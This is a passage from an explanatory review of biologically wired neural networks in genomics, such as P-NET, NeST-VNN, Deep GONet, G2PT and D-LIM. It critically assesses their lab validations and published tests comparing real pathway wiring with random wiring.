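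The top genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known to drive prostate cancer. This is reassuring but expected, because these genes are often altered in advanced tumours and any accurate model should use them. Less expected genes included MDM4 and FGFR1. Among the pathways, cell cycle checkpoints and regulation by TP53 ranked highly. The team also found that the values of highly ranked units differed more between primary and advanced tumours. Training rewards this difference, so finding it doesn't confirm that the units track the activity of their pathways.

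### The laboratory tests of MDM4

The gene MDM4 encodes a protein that blocks p53, the product of TP53. Since p53 can stop damaged cells from dividing, extra copies of MDM4 might help a tumour grow. Elmarakeby and colleagues examined this in several ways.

They first re-examined a published experiment in which researchers had made prostate cancer cells overproduce one of 17,255 gene products at a time. Cells with too much MDM4 were more resistant to enzalutamide, a drug that blocks the male hormone receptor. They then disabled MDM4 with CRISPR in four prostate cancer cell lines, and viability fell by about 50 to 80% over 12 days. Finally, they treated cell lines with RO-5963, which inhibits MDM4 and the related protein MDM2. Lines with intact TP53 were more sensitive than lines with a mutated copy, as expected if the compound works by releasing p53.

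These results are good evidence that some prostate cancer cells depend on MDM4, although the inhibitor result is less specific than the CRISPR result because blocking MDM2 also releases p53. The review *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* describes MDM4 as a potential treatment target that P-NET revealed.

All three experiments test a gene, and none compares the measured state of the TP53 pathway in cells with the value of P-NET's TP53 units. The network may not have been needed to find MDM4, since extra copies of the gene were much more common in advanced tumours than in primary ones (p < 0.00001), and a gene-by-gene comparison of the same tumours would have detected that. Showing that P-NET's ranking adds something would require running the same experiments on genes that such a comparison ranks highly and P-NET doesn't.

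### NeST, a hierarchy made for cancer

Unlike GO and Reactome, which describe cells in general, NeST (Nested Systems in Tumors) is a hierarchy of protein assemblies built specifically for cancer. *A deep learning model of tumor cell architecture elucidates response and resistance* describes how researchers built it. They used 61 cancer proteins as bait, pulling each out of cells and identifying the proteins attached to it. They combined the results with other data, such as which genes are active together, to estimate how closely each pair among about 19,000 proteins is associated. A program then searched for densely connected groups of proteins at different scales and found about 2,300. NeST consists of the 395 groups in which tumours have more mutations than chance would explain.

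For the neural network, the team kept 131 assemblies that contain at least five of the 718 genes covered by common clinical tests. NeST-VNN has the same three inputs per gene as P-NET and the same kind of loss as DCell. The team trained a separate network for each drug, with no drug branch, so the states of the assemblies can be specific to the drug, unlike those in DrugCell.

Work on NeST-VNN focused on palbociclib, a breast cancer drug that inhibits CDK4 and CDK6, two enzymes that allow a cell to start copying its DNA. Fewer than half of patients respond to such drugs, and nearly all who do eventually become resistant. In cell lines, NeST-VNN predicted the response to palbociclib significantly better than elastic net or an ordinary neural network, but not significantly better than a random forest. It was the best of the four methods for 32 of the 51 drugs tested.

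When the team divided cell lines at the median, those that NeST-VNN classed as resistant had six times the odds of actually being resistant as those it classed as sensitive. The odds ratio rose to 40 when the model left uncertain cell lines unclassified, but these made up 66% of the total.

The patient test used 226 people with breast cancer from the GENIE registry, so some may also have been in DrugCell's test. All had received hormone therapy, and 67 had also received a CDK4/6 inhibitor. Among those 67, the death rate of patients classed as sensitive was about a fifth of that of patients classed as strongly resistant. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.05 to 0.91, so the true difference could be very large or slight. Among the 159 patients who didn't receive the inhibitor, survival did not differ significantly between the classes. This comparison, which DrugCell's test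 lacked, makes it less likely that the model simply identifies patients with a better outlook. However, a significant difference in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, and doctors chose who received the inhibitor rather than assigning it at random.

### Disrupting and activating the assemblies

NeST-VNN's importance score measures how well an assembly's state tracks the network's prediction. The team selected eight "core" assemblies with high scores and little overlap, covering 90 genes. The importance of assemblies was similar in cell lines, xenografts and patients, but the importance of single mutations was not. The team concludes that the effects of mutations on assemblies are more stable than individual mutations. Part of this stability may come from the network itself, because scores rise with an assembly's size and its closeness to the output, which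 are the same for every dataset.

The team tested the core assemblies against a published CRISPR experiment that disabled genes across the genome in breast cancer cells treated with palbociclib. Genes that affected growth under the drug were more concentrated in the core assemblies than in less important ones (p = 0.005). The difference disappeared in an experiment without palbociclib, so these genes don't simply matter for growth in general. In a new experiment, the team disabled CDK4 or CDK6 instead of giving the drug, along with a second gene in the same cells. For the six core assemblies they could test, losing the second gene tended to improve growth. These experiments support the selection of groups of genes, whereas P-NET's follow-up covered only a single gene.

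Disabling genes does not closely mimic what happens to some assemblies in tumours. NeST:85, a group of 15 proteins that help control gene activity by modifying the packaging of DNA, is mostly affected by extra gene copies. The team therefore used a version of CRISPR that increases a gene's activity instead of destroying the gene. They applied it to five members of NeST:85 in lung cancer cells, but failed to raise MYC because those cells already produce a lot of it.

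Under palbociclib, cells with increased KAT6A or TBL1XR1 were about 2.5 times as likely to be copying their DNA as control cells, and cells with increased RUNX1 were about 1.5 times as likely. Increasing KAT6A or TBL1XR1 also more than doubled the phosphorylation of RB, the protein through which CDK4 and CDK6 control cell division. These genes can thus counteract the drug, as the tumour data suggested. The experiment changed them one at a time and measured cell division, so it doesn't establish that they act through a common assembly. One could test the NeST:85 units themselves by measuring the chemical marks that this assembly adds to or removes from DNA's packaging proteins, and checking whether the units' state follows those marks across cell lines with similar drug responses.

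## Alternatives to a fixed hierarchy

The networks described so far can use only the connections in their hierarchy, so they miss any that the hierarchy lacks. They also need weights for listed connections that don't affect the phenotype. Later designs loosen the restriction to listed connections or start from a different rule. They also change the basis for naming a unit after a cell component. DCell does so solely because genes outside that component can't reach the unit.

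### Discouraging unlisted connections

*Deep GONet* (Bourgeais, Zehraoui and colleagues, 2021) keeps every possible connection between neighbouring layers but penalises those that GO does not list. The network uses gene activity to tell cancer samples from normal ones. Its input comes from 54,675 probes, short DNA sequences on a chip that measure the activity of particular genes. A third of the probes have no GO annotation, so strict GO wiring would exclude them.

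The six hidden layers correspond to six levels of GO's biological processes, from specific to general, with one unit per term. The loss adds a penalty to the usual classification error:

L = classification error + α Σₗ ‖W(l) ⊗ (1 − C(l))‖²

W(l) is the table of weights leading into layer l. C(l) is a table of the same shape, with a 1 where GO lists the connection and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊗ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The penalty leaves out the listed weights and adds up the squares of the rest, multiplied by α. A listed weight of 2 adds nothing to the penalty, while an unlisted weight of 0.5 adds 0.25α. The network is an ordinary one when α is 0, and it comes closer to GO's wiring as α grows.

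Bourgeais and colleagues chose α = 0.01 as a compromise. At that setting, accuracy on held-out samples averaged about 92%, compared with 94.5% without a penalty. The model they examined in detail misclassified 7.5% of samples, compared with 4.9% for an ordinary three-layer network, though they describe their network's performance as similar to that of standard methods. On a second dataset, with 11 types of cancer, Deep GONet was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

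At α = 10, the weights on unlisted connections shrink almost to zero, and accuracy falls to 66%, which is what a model gets by labeling every sample as cancer. Bourgeais and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions need some unlisted connections. But P-NET learns without any, so the penalty may have outweighed the classification error during training. Removing the unlisted connections before training would show which explanation is right.

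Even at α = 0.01, the network follows GO less closely than the average weights suggest. A listed connection has on average about 1,000 times the weight of an unlisted one, but GO lists only 48,000 of the 90 million connections. The unlisted ones are therefore almost 1,900 times as numerous, and their combined weight is at least comparable. A squared penalty allows this because it penalizes many small weights less than one large weight with the same sum. One unlisted weight of 0.1 adds 0.01α to the penalty, while a hundred weights of 0.001 add 0.0001α in total and can have the same effect if their inputs rise and fall together.

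Because the wiring no longer guarantees that each unit matches its name, the team tested whether it does. For each of the 1,574 units in the first hidden layer, they set all probes to their average values except those belonging to one GO term, recorded how strongly the unit responded, and repeated this for every term.

| Response of the unit | Units |
|---|---|
| Strongest to its own term's probes | 850 |
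| Own term's probes ranked 2nd to 16th | 121 |
| Only to other terms' probes | 12 |
| None to any term's probes | 591 |

The units that contributed most to the predictions generally responded best to their own probes. This mainly confirms that the penalty worked, since a unit with its largest weights on its own probes should respond best to them. The test doesn't compare any unit with a measurement of the process it stands for, which Bourgeais and colleagues leave to future work.

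One exception is a unit that stands for a process that reduces production of CCL4, a signalling protein of the immune system. It ranked 15th in its contribution to the predictions, yet it did not respond to its own two probes. Of the 1,000 strongest unlisted connections from the input layer, 890 led to this unit. Most such connections come from probes without annotations, so during training the unit had apparently come to take input from genes that GO leaves out. Anyone who relied on its label would have mistaken its high rank for evidence of a connection between cancer and CCL4.

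A master's thesis by Lieftinck (2025), *From Latent to Blatant Space*, applies a similar idea to an autoencoder trained on the activity of 1,000 genes in 9,797 tumour samples. The version with "soft links", connections that GO doesn't list, reproduced its input more accurately than either the version with fixed GO wiring or a fully connected network. Lieftinck proposes the new links as candidate relations between processes, but they would need separate evidence, because a link can also reduce the reconstruction error if two processes merely tend to change together in tumours.

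### Removing listed connections

ParsVNN, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, prunes the connections and subsystems of a visible neural network, keeping those that contribute most to predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs. They built a separate pruned network for each of five cancer types, so the hierarchy could differ between them.

Pruning requires a penalty that can reduce a weight to exactly zero, which Deep GONet's squared penalty rarely does. Suppose the prediction error depends on a weight w as (w − 0.3)², so that 0.3 would be best without a penalty. Adding w² moves the best value to 0.15, while adding the absolute value |w| moves it to 0. The squared penalty's pull toward zero weakens as the weight shrinks, but the absolute value's pull stays constant. The same principle can remove a whole subsystem if the penalty is the square root of the sum of its squared weights,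 which either keeps the weights as a group or sets them all to zero.

Huang and colleagues report that the pruned networks were better than competing methods at predicting drug responses and identifying genes that drive cancer. They also found that the selected pathways could help predict patient outcomes and suggest synergistic drug pairs. These results support the selection of pathways, as DrugCell's experiments did, but they don't show what the surviving units compute.

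A pruned network is easier to read because it has fewer units to explain. But pruning can remove a subsystem that is still relevant. When two GO terms contain nearly the same genes, the network may need only one, and small differences in the data can determine which remains. Pruning can also make a label too broad. If a unit for DNA repair keeps its connections to only five of 60 genes, its value depends on those five, although its label still refers to the whole process. ParsVNN also can't recover a connection that GO doesn't list.

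### Attention along the hierarchy

The Genotype-to-Phenotype Transformer (G2PT) keeps GO's connections but lets their strength vary from person to person. *Mechanistic genotype-phenotype translation using hierarchical transformers* (Lee, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses it to predict the ratio of triglycerides, a type of fat, to HDL cholesterol in the blood. A high ratio is a sign of insulin resistance. The data came from 423,888 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. In April 2025 the team revised the paper under the title *A genotype-phenotype transformer to assess and explain polygenic risk*.

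The inputs are genetic variants, single positions in the DNA where people differ. Each person has two copies of most positions and can carry the rarer version on neither, one or both. G2PT represents every variant, gene and subsystem as a node with a list of 64 numbers, and updates these lists in a fixed order:

1. Genes receive information from their variants.
2. Subsystems receive information from their genes.
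3. Larger subsystems receive information from the smaller ones inside them.
4. Smaller subsystems receive information back from the larger ones.
5. Genes receive information back from their subsystems.

In each step, a mechanism called attention determines how much a node takes from each of its neighbours. For node i and neighbour j, the attention weight is:

αᵢⱼ = softmax( (Eᵢ Wq) · (Eⱼ Wk) / √d )

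Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the two nodes' current lists, Wq and Wk are tables of learned weights, and d is the length of the lists. The expression in brackets is a score for how well the two lists match. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so a node's attention weights add up to 1. If a subsystem has three genes with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The node then adds a transformed, weighted sum of its neighbours' lists to its own. G2PT does this four times in parallel with different learned weights, so a node can weight its neighbours in several ways.

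Finally, the network builds a list for the participant from sex, age and ten numbers that describe ancestry. It updates this list by attention over all genes and subsystems, then predicts the logarithm of the ratio.

G2PT therefore keeps much of the fixed hierarchy, since two nodes without a listed connection still can't exchange information directly. It differs by also passing information downward, in steps 4 and 5. In the toy network from the chapter on wiring, losing gene C could not alter subsystem 1, which contains only A and B. In G2PT, information about C can travel up to a shared parent and back down to subsystem 1. This lets the network respond to combinations of variants in related subsystems, but a subsystem's state no longer describes only its own genes.

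### What G2PT found

In the first version, G2PT accounted for 14.4% of the variation in the ratio, more than a penalised linear regression or a method based on decision trees. Some of that share presumably comes from sex and age. Lee and colleagues describe the competing models' input as a table of variants. If those models didn't also receive sex and age, part of G2PT's lead isn't due to its design.

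The revision compares G2PT with more methods, including polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many variants. G2PT predicted best, although it used only a few thousand variants and some of the scores used hundreds of thousands. When Lee and colleagues removed both genes and subsystems from the network, accuracy fell substantially, but it fell only modestly when they removed the subsystems alone or the connections among them. Most of GO's hierarchy thus contributes little to accuracy, and the case for including it depends on whether it helps people interpret the model.

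To interpret the network, the team looked for subsystems whose attention weight correlates with the predicted ratio across participants. Many of the 20 subsystems they selected concern the transport and storage of fats. Surprisingly, they also included the production of immunoglobulins, or antibodies, which the model linked to 18 variants in nine genes. In the published reviews of *A genotype-phenotype transformer*, a referee called this scoring potentially circular, because a subsystem that influences the prediction will correlate with it. The team agreed that attention is not causal evidence and now presents such findings as hypotheses.

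Outside evidence supports some of the genes. Of the 123 genes that the first version ranked as important, 29 are known to alter triglycerides or HDL cholesterol in mice when disrupted, a significantly larger number than expected by chance. Human studies had not previously linked four of the 29 to these traits. In the revision, one variant could have acted through either APOA5 or BUD13. G2PT favoured APOA5, which separate sequencing data also support. Both checks concern genes, so they don't show whether the state of a subsystem matches its activity in the body.

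### The APOC1–CETP interaction

The main genetic interaction in the first version involves CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles in exchange for triglycerides, and APOC1, which inhibits CETP. Earlier studies suggest that one variant reduces CETP production and another reduces APOC1 production. The CETP variant lowers the ratio and the APOC1 variant raises it. People with both have the same average ratio as people with neither. Lee and colleagues interpret this as compensation, since losing some of the inhibitor matters less when there is also less CETP to inhibit.

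The biology is plausible, but the cancellation alone isn't evidence of an interaction. If one variant raises the logarithm of the ratio by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1, the two effects would cancel in people with both variants even without an interaction.

The team also found that the two variants occur together unusually often in participants for whom the model gave high attention to HDL particle remodelling. The variants are on different chromosomes, so people inherit them independently. The correlation probably comes from selecting participants by the model's attention. It suggests that the model uses the two variants together, but doesn't establish that they interact in the body.

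The stronger evidence is a regression with a separate term for the interaction:

ratio = α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ + α₁₂V₁V₂ + terms for sex and age

V₁ and V₂ describe a person's variants, and α₁₂ is zero if their effects are additive. For this pair and six others, α₁₂ differed significantly from zero after correction for the number of pairs tested. The result still needs confirmation in other people because the model that selected the subsystems had already been trained on the whole population.

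The gene involved is less certain than the location. The variant assigned to APOC1 lies between that gene and APOE, another important gene for blood fats. *Pairwise effects between lipid GWAS genes modulate lipid plasma levels* describes an earlier search among 28 variants in the UK Biobank, which found 25 interactions affecting blood fats, 19 of them involving the region around APOE. That makes an interaction there more believable but doesn't show which gene is responsible.

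In the revision, the team used other methods besides choosing the nearest gene to assign variants to genes, and the main example changed to an interaction between CETP and APOA4. The APOA4 variant lies inside a different gene, SIK3, but G2PT links it to APOA4 using gene regulation data. The genes named in a reported interaction therefore depend on this assignment as well as on GO.

A referee also objected that if one variant affects only triglycerides and another affects only HDL, their effects on the ratio of triglycerides to HDL might look like an interaction. Suppose triglycerides are 2 and HDL is 1, so the ratio is 2. Raising triglycerides to 3 gives a ratio of 3, and halving HDL gives 4. If the effects added, both changes together would give 5, but the ratio is actually 6. On a logarithmic scale the effects do add, because the logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms.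 G2PT predicts the logarithm, so the objection applies only to tests or graphs that use the raw ratio.

The team's simulations are a better guide to how far to trust the 40 interactions listed in the revision. With 400,000 simulated participants and realistic genetic effects, G2PT could recover about 10% of the true interactions at a precision of 50%, meaning that half of the pairs it reported would be false. The downward flow of information helped most when the two variants belonged to different but related subsystems.

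### Separate traits for separate genes

D-LIM, short for Direct-Latent Interpretable Model, needs no database of subsystems. Wang, Allauzen and colleagues (2026), in *D-LIM*, start from the hypothesis that each gene affects fitness through a molecular trait of its own. For an enzyme, the trait might be its activity. With two genes, A and B, the hypothesis is:

fitness = f( φA(mutation in A), φB(mutation in B) )

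φA maps each mutation in gene A to a value of that gene's trait, φB does the same for B, and f combines the two values. The genes can interact because f can be a curved surface, but a mutation in A can never alter B's trait. The network learns the trait values and the surface from fitness measurements.

If the model predicts well, the data are compatible with separate traits, but if it fails, something in the hypothesis is wrong. For example, a mutation might reshape protein A so that it binds only to certain versions of protein B. The mutation's effect would then depend on which version of protein B it meets, so a single value could not describe it. DCell's accuracy does not test GO in this way, because DCell's loss and large groups of units can compensate for poor wiring.

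The test works only if f is restricted. A sufficiently flexible function could give every mutation its own value and reproduce the fitness of every pair, regardless of the biology. Wang and colleagues therefore ask whether a low-dimensional, continuous surface can account for the interactions. The data must also include many mutations per gene. DCell's yeast data record each gene only as present or missing, which leaves four combinations for any pair. An f can always be found to fit four values, so these data could not refute the hypothesis.

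Wang and colleagues applied D-LIM to metabolic pathways, contacts between proteins, and yeast adapting to different environments. They report that it was about as accurate as the best existing methods and had a limited ability to predict the effects of mutations outside the range of the training data. Its traits are harder to interpret because they have no names, and even the direction of their scales is arbitrary, as it is for DCell's states. A reader can tell that a value belongs to gene A, but would need a separate measurement of the enzyme to call it "enzyme activity".

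### Modelling the reactions in a pathway

Most networks wired with Reactome leave out its reactions. *Knowledge-driven interpretable neural networks provide mechanistic insight* (Ke and Yu, 2026) describes a framework that includes them. The framework places measured molecules in a graph of the pathway, models the reactions analytically, and estimates the strength of the functional associations between molecules. This produces smaller networks within each pathway, rather than just a score for the whole pathway.

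A reaction specifies more about how molecules interact than membership of a group does. In textbook chemistry, the rate of a reaction between molecules A and B is proportional to the product of their amounts. A DCell unit that receives these two amounts as inputs could learn this relationship or almost any other. Building the reaction formula into the unit limits what it can compute, so the unit's name describes its calculation as well as its inputs. This helps only if the formula suits the data, and most experiments measure amounts of molecules at one moment, whereas a reaction formula describes how they change over time.

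Ke and Yu tested the framework on data about gene regulation by small RNA molecules in breast cancer and on metabolite measurements in COVID-19. In both, it identified immune and metabolic pathways relevant to the disease. Any analysis of these diseases would be likely to identify such pathways, so finding them doesn't show that the estimated reactions are correct. A stronger test would be to block one reaction in cells and compare the resulting changes in the surrounding molecules with the model's predictions.

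| Design | What is fixed | What is learned | What a unit's name rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep GONet | The layers and the GO term for each unit | All weights, with a penalty on unlisted connections | The tendency of the penalty to favour the term's own genes |
| ParsVNN | The full set of connections that may be used | Which connections and subsystems to keep, and their weights | The genes that remain after pruning |
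| G2PT | The connections among variants, genes and GO terms | How each node responds to its neighbours | The node's position in GO, though information also arrives from other branches |
| D-LIM | A separate trait for each gene | The effect of each mutation on the trait, and the function that gives fitness | The gene; the trait itself has no name without further measurements |
| Ke and Yu's framework | The pathway graph and the analytical treatment of reactions | The strength of associations between molecules | The measured molecule and its reactions in the pathway |

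## Comparing real wiring with random wiring

Most of these designs assume that biological connections help a network more than other connections would. To test this, researchers replace the biological connections with random ones, keeping the number of inputs to each unit the same, then retrain the network and compare its accuracy with the original's. If the original predicts better, the biological connections helped. If the two are equally accurate, any benefit of the design may come from sparsity. A sparse network has only a small fraction of the possible connections, so it has fewer weights to fit and is less likely to fit noise.

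### The control in a network with four genes

The toy network from the chapter on wiring is small enough to show what the control can detect. In its hierarchy, genes A and B belong to subsystem 1, and genes C and D belong to subsystem 2. The table shows this wiring and two random alternatives, with a 1 marking each connection.

| Gene | Real: subsystem 1 | Real: subsystem 2 | Random X: subsystem 1 | Random X: subsystem 2 | Random Y: subsystem 1 | Random Y: subsystem 2 |
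|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each wiring uses four of the eight possible connections and gives each subsystem two genes, so all three networks have the same number of weights. The real wiring and wiring X differ only in which genes are connected to the same subsystem.

If a real cell grows exactly as the toy network predicted, its growth is 0.75 when it loses only A, B or C, 0.65 when it loses both A and B, and 0.13 when it loses both B and C. A network with wiring X can't reproduce these values with any choice of weights. In wiring X, A and C feed the same unit, and because losing either gene alone has the same effect on growth, the unit must have the same value in both cases. The root therefore receives the same inputs for a strain without A and B as for a strain without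 B and C, and predicts the same growth for both, although one should be 0.65 and the other 0.13. The real wiring fits both values with the same number of weights.

A larger random network can avoid this limit. If subsystem 1 and the root each had several units, losing A and losing C could produce different patterns in subsystem 1 that have the same effect on growth when B is present but different effects when B is missing. DCell has at least 20 units per subsystem, so it might fit its data well even with the wrong genes grouped together. If real and random wiring give equal accuracy, the biology in the wiring may be irrelevant to the phenotype, or the network may be flexible enough to fit the data without it.

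### Fifteen published networks

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, applied this control to 15 networks that use pathway databases. They had collected 20, but five lacked usable code or data. Some have a single layer of pathways. P-NET and BINN, a network for protein measurements, stack several layers of Reactome pathways and are the most similar to DCell. Others turn the pathways into graphs or images and feed these to networks designed for them.

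For each network, the team randomly split the samples 20 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and ran both versions. They used the original developers' settings where these were available. Otherwise they tuned the settings on the version with real pathways, so any advantage from tuning should have gone to that version.

No network was significantly more accurate with real pathways than with random ones, and three (MPVNN, DeepKEGG and pathDNN) were significantly less accurate. In the table, the C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of survival the model predicts correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

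| Network | What it predicts | Measure | Real wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Primary or advanced prostate cancer | AUC (area under the ROC curve) | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| BINN | Patient group, from protein levels | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937 to 0.958 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| Cox-PASNet | Survival | C-index | 0.672 | 0.672 |
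| pathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Survival in ten types of cancer | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

The three significant differences are small, and two of them depend heavily on particular cancers. DeepKEGG's difference is an average over six cancer types, and almost four-fifths of it comes from bladder cancer, where random wiring raised the AUC from 0.951 to 0.973. The real wiring did slightly better in two of the other types.

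MPVNN's results for individual cancers show larger differences than its average, in both directions. For colorectal cancer, the C-index was 0.651 with real wiring and 0.746 with random wiring, while for liver cancer it was 0.710 with real wiring and 0.598 with random wiring. Random wiring did better in six cancers and real wiring in three, with one tie. Caranzano and colleagues attribute this variability to MPVNN's design, which contains only one pathway, a chain of growth signals called PI3K-Akt. Moving a few connections in such a small network can change its results considerably.

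The main comparison used only one random wiring for each network, and that wiring might have suited the data by chance. The team checked for this in the five networks that were quick enough to train: PINNet, BINN, DeepKEGG, PathCNN and PASNet. They generated 30 random wirings for each network, ran each wiring 20 times, and found that the original random wiring was typical. They did not check MPVNN and pathDNN, so an unusually good random wiring could still explain those two networks' results.

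Ranking the real wiring among the 30 random ones would also be a more direct test. If biology made no difference, the real wiring would have a 1 in 31 chance of coming first, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

### Which connections to randomise

The team's shuffling rule preserves the number of genes in each pathway but not the number of pathways each gene belongs to. Wiring Y in the four-gene table follows this rule, but it places gene A in both subsystems and gene D in neither, so deleting D could no longer affect the prediction.

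Random assignment mostly spreads a real database's connections more evenly across genes. In pathDNN, genes belong to 8.4 pathways on average, but the median gene belongs to only three, because a few genes belong to a great many. Random assignment brings most genes close to the average, so a typical gene gains connections. This may partly explain why pathDNN did slightly better with random wiring.

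A stricter control swaps the destinations of two connections at a time. Moving B to subsystem 2 and C to subsystem 1 produces wiring X, in which every gene and subsystem keeps its number of connections. Many such swaps scramble the groups without giving genes with few connections a larger role.

A hierarchy also has connections between pathways. Caranzano and colleagues randomised these connections in P-NET, BINN and Pathformer, a network for diagnosis and prognosis. Pathformer's score is the macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results.

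| Network | Real wiring | Random links from genes to pathways | Random links between pathways | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | 0.899 | 0.896 | 0.887 | 0.892 |
| BINN | 0.944 | 0.958 | not tested | 0.937 |
| Pathformer | 0.609 | 0.614 | not tested | 0.587 |

All three networks scored lower on average with both kinds of link randomised than with the real wiring. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and all three networks would score lower by chance one time in eight. The pattern is still worth a larger test, because DCell's central idea is to nest small components in larger ones, and most of the 15 networks make little or no use of that nesting.

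The "real" wiring also depends on the designer. According to *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, there is no standard way to convert a pathway database into a network. Designers decide how many layers to use, whether genes may skip a layer, and when to merge or cut intermediate pathways, and they often document these decisions poorly. One conversion of Reactome might therefore do better than random wiring even if another does not.

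### How much the statistics can rule out

Caranzano and colleagues conclude that randomly wired networks perform as well as biologically wired ones. However, they tested whether the two differ, and a test that finds no difference may lack the precision to detect one.

P-NET's average AUC over the 20 runs was 0.899 (standard deviation 0.021) with real wiring and 0.892 (standard deviation 0.027) with both kinds of link randomised. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.007 would be roughly −0.01 to 0.02, so real wiring could slightly lower the AUC or modestly raise it.

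The runs are not independent, however, because they draw on the same patients, and any two training sets share about 80% of their samples. A common correction adds the ratio of test samples to training samples to the factor 1/20 in the variance formula, which gives 1/20 + 0.2/0.8 = 0.30. This makes the interval about 2.4 times as wide, or roughly −0.03 to 0.04.

The same correction weakens the evidence that random wiring was better. In pathDNN, the difference was 0.005 and both versions had a standard deviation of 0.007. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors before the correction and 0.9 after it. Both estimates are rough because they leave out the pairing of the runs. The team's Wilcoxon test compares the two versions split by split, which can make it more precise.

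To support a claim of equality, researchers would choose the largest difference they consider unimportant, such as 0.01, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Cox-PASNet might pass this test, because both versions reached 0.672 with a standard deviation of only 0.002, but P-NET would not.

Some of the tasks also leave little room for the wiring to matter. PASNet predicts survival only a little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60, and its accuracy varies greatly from one data split to another. PINNet scores almost perfectly with either wiring, perhaps because a few genes are enough to make the diagnosis. Caranzano and colleagues considered this possibility and removed the most predictive inputs step by step. Accuracy fell, but the real pathways gave no significant advantage at any stage.

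Together, the 15 comparisons make a large and general benefit from pathway wiring unlikely, but they could have missed a benefit of one or two percentage points in a particular network.

### Whether sparsity is the reason

The paper's title attributes the success of these networks to sparsity, but its main comparison can't establish that because the real and random versions are equally sparse. Their equal accuracy shows at most that the choice of connections doesn't matter. Testing the effect of sparsity requires varying the number of connections.

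The team randomly removed between 60% and 99% of the possible connections in the same five networks for which they had generated 30 wirings, this time without keeping the number of genes per pathway. Pathway databases typically leave out 97 to 99% of the connections between genes and pathways. That level of sparsity was never significantly better than the best random level, and in BINN and DeepKEGG it was significantly worse (p ≤ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷).

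The comparison somewhat favours the random levels, because the team picked the best one using the test data. When several levels are about equally good, the highest score is partly luck. Caranzano and colleagues acknowledge this and advise choosing the level on separate validation data. In the other three networks, the pathway level did not differ significantly from the best one, so accuracy there seems to depend little on the exact degree of sparsity, at least within this range.

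Comparisons with dense networks provide the evidence that sparsity helps at all. In one such comparison, P-NET did better than a dense network on small training sets. Similarly, *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* reports that a sparse layer between genes and pathways was important to the accuracy of a network that predicts inflammatory bowel disease from a person's genotype. The layer helped because it let the network represent interactions without too many weights.

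The bowel disease researchers then compared four ways to choose the same number of connections. The first took them from KEGG, a pathway database, and the second chose them at random. The third used RigL, an algorithm that drops weak connections during training and adds new ones where they seem most useful. The fourth used a strong penalty on the absolute values of the weights, as ParsVNN does.

Random connections gave the best results, surprisingly doing better than connections selected from the data, even though RigL and the penalty can respond to whatever predicts the disease. Learned selection may pick up noise, which random selection cannot do. The KEGG version was also limited because only a third of the genes in the dataset belonged to a KEGG pathway. If the random version spread its connections over all the genes, it had access to information that the KEGG version lacked.

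A study of cognitive decline supports the biological wiring, though only by one measure of error. *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline* describes a network, HINN, that connects several layers of molecular data and predicts scores on tests of memory and thinking. Its developers replaced the biological links between layers with random links or all possible links, or removed them entirely. In the version without links, information could still pass through some extra, densely connected units.

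For most of the cognitive tests, every replacement increased the mean squared error. Random links increased it most on ADAS11 and MMSE and made less difference on the other tests. The fully connected version had the highest error on ADAS11. The developers conclude that biological connections, and not just sparsity, reduced the error on ADAS11 and MMSE.

When networks are compared by mean absolute error instead of mean squared error, some of the altered networks were slightly better than HINN on ADAS11, MMSE and a third test, and HINN was best only on a test of word recall. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the two measures can rank the same networks differently. A network that is off by 2 points for each of four people has a mean absolute error of 2 and a mean squared error of 4. One that is off by 1, 1, 1 and 4 points has a lower mean absolute error, 1.75, but a higher mean squared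 error, 4.75. HINN's wiring may therefore have prevented a few large errors without improving the typical prediction. That could be useful in practice, but it could also depend on a handful of unusual patients.

*Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks tolerate false links because they prune them during training. This would help explain why mistakes in a database do little damage. It would not fully explain why random wiring works, since nearly all the links in random wiring are false and most of the true ones are missing, and pruning cannot restore them.

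### Do both versions select the same genes?

Many researchers choose biological wiring more for interpretability than for accuracy. *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* states that such wiring can significantly improve the interpretability of a black-box network. Caranzano and colleagues tested part of this claim on four networks by comparing the input features ranked as important under real wiring with those ranked as important under random wiring.

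In an analysis with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, genes already linked to Alzheimer's disease in the AlzGene database contributed significantly in both versions of PINNet (p < 0.001 for each). For DeepKEGG, the 100 highest-ranked features were checked against GeDiPNet, a database of links between genes and diseases. Of these, 21 were tumour-related in the version with real pathways and 20 in the random version.

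PASNet's data came without feature names to look up, so Caranzano and colleagues instead compared the complete rankings from its real and random versions. They did the same for BINN. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.56 for BINN and 0.4 for PASNet, which they call a moderate to strong alignment.

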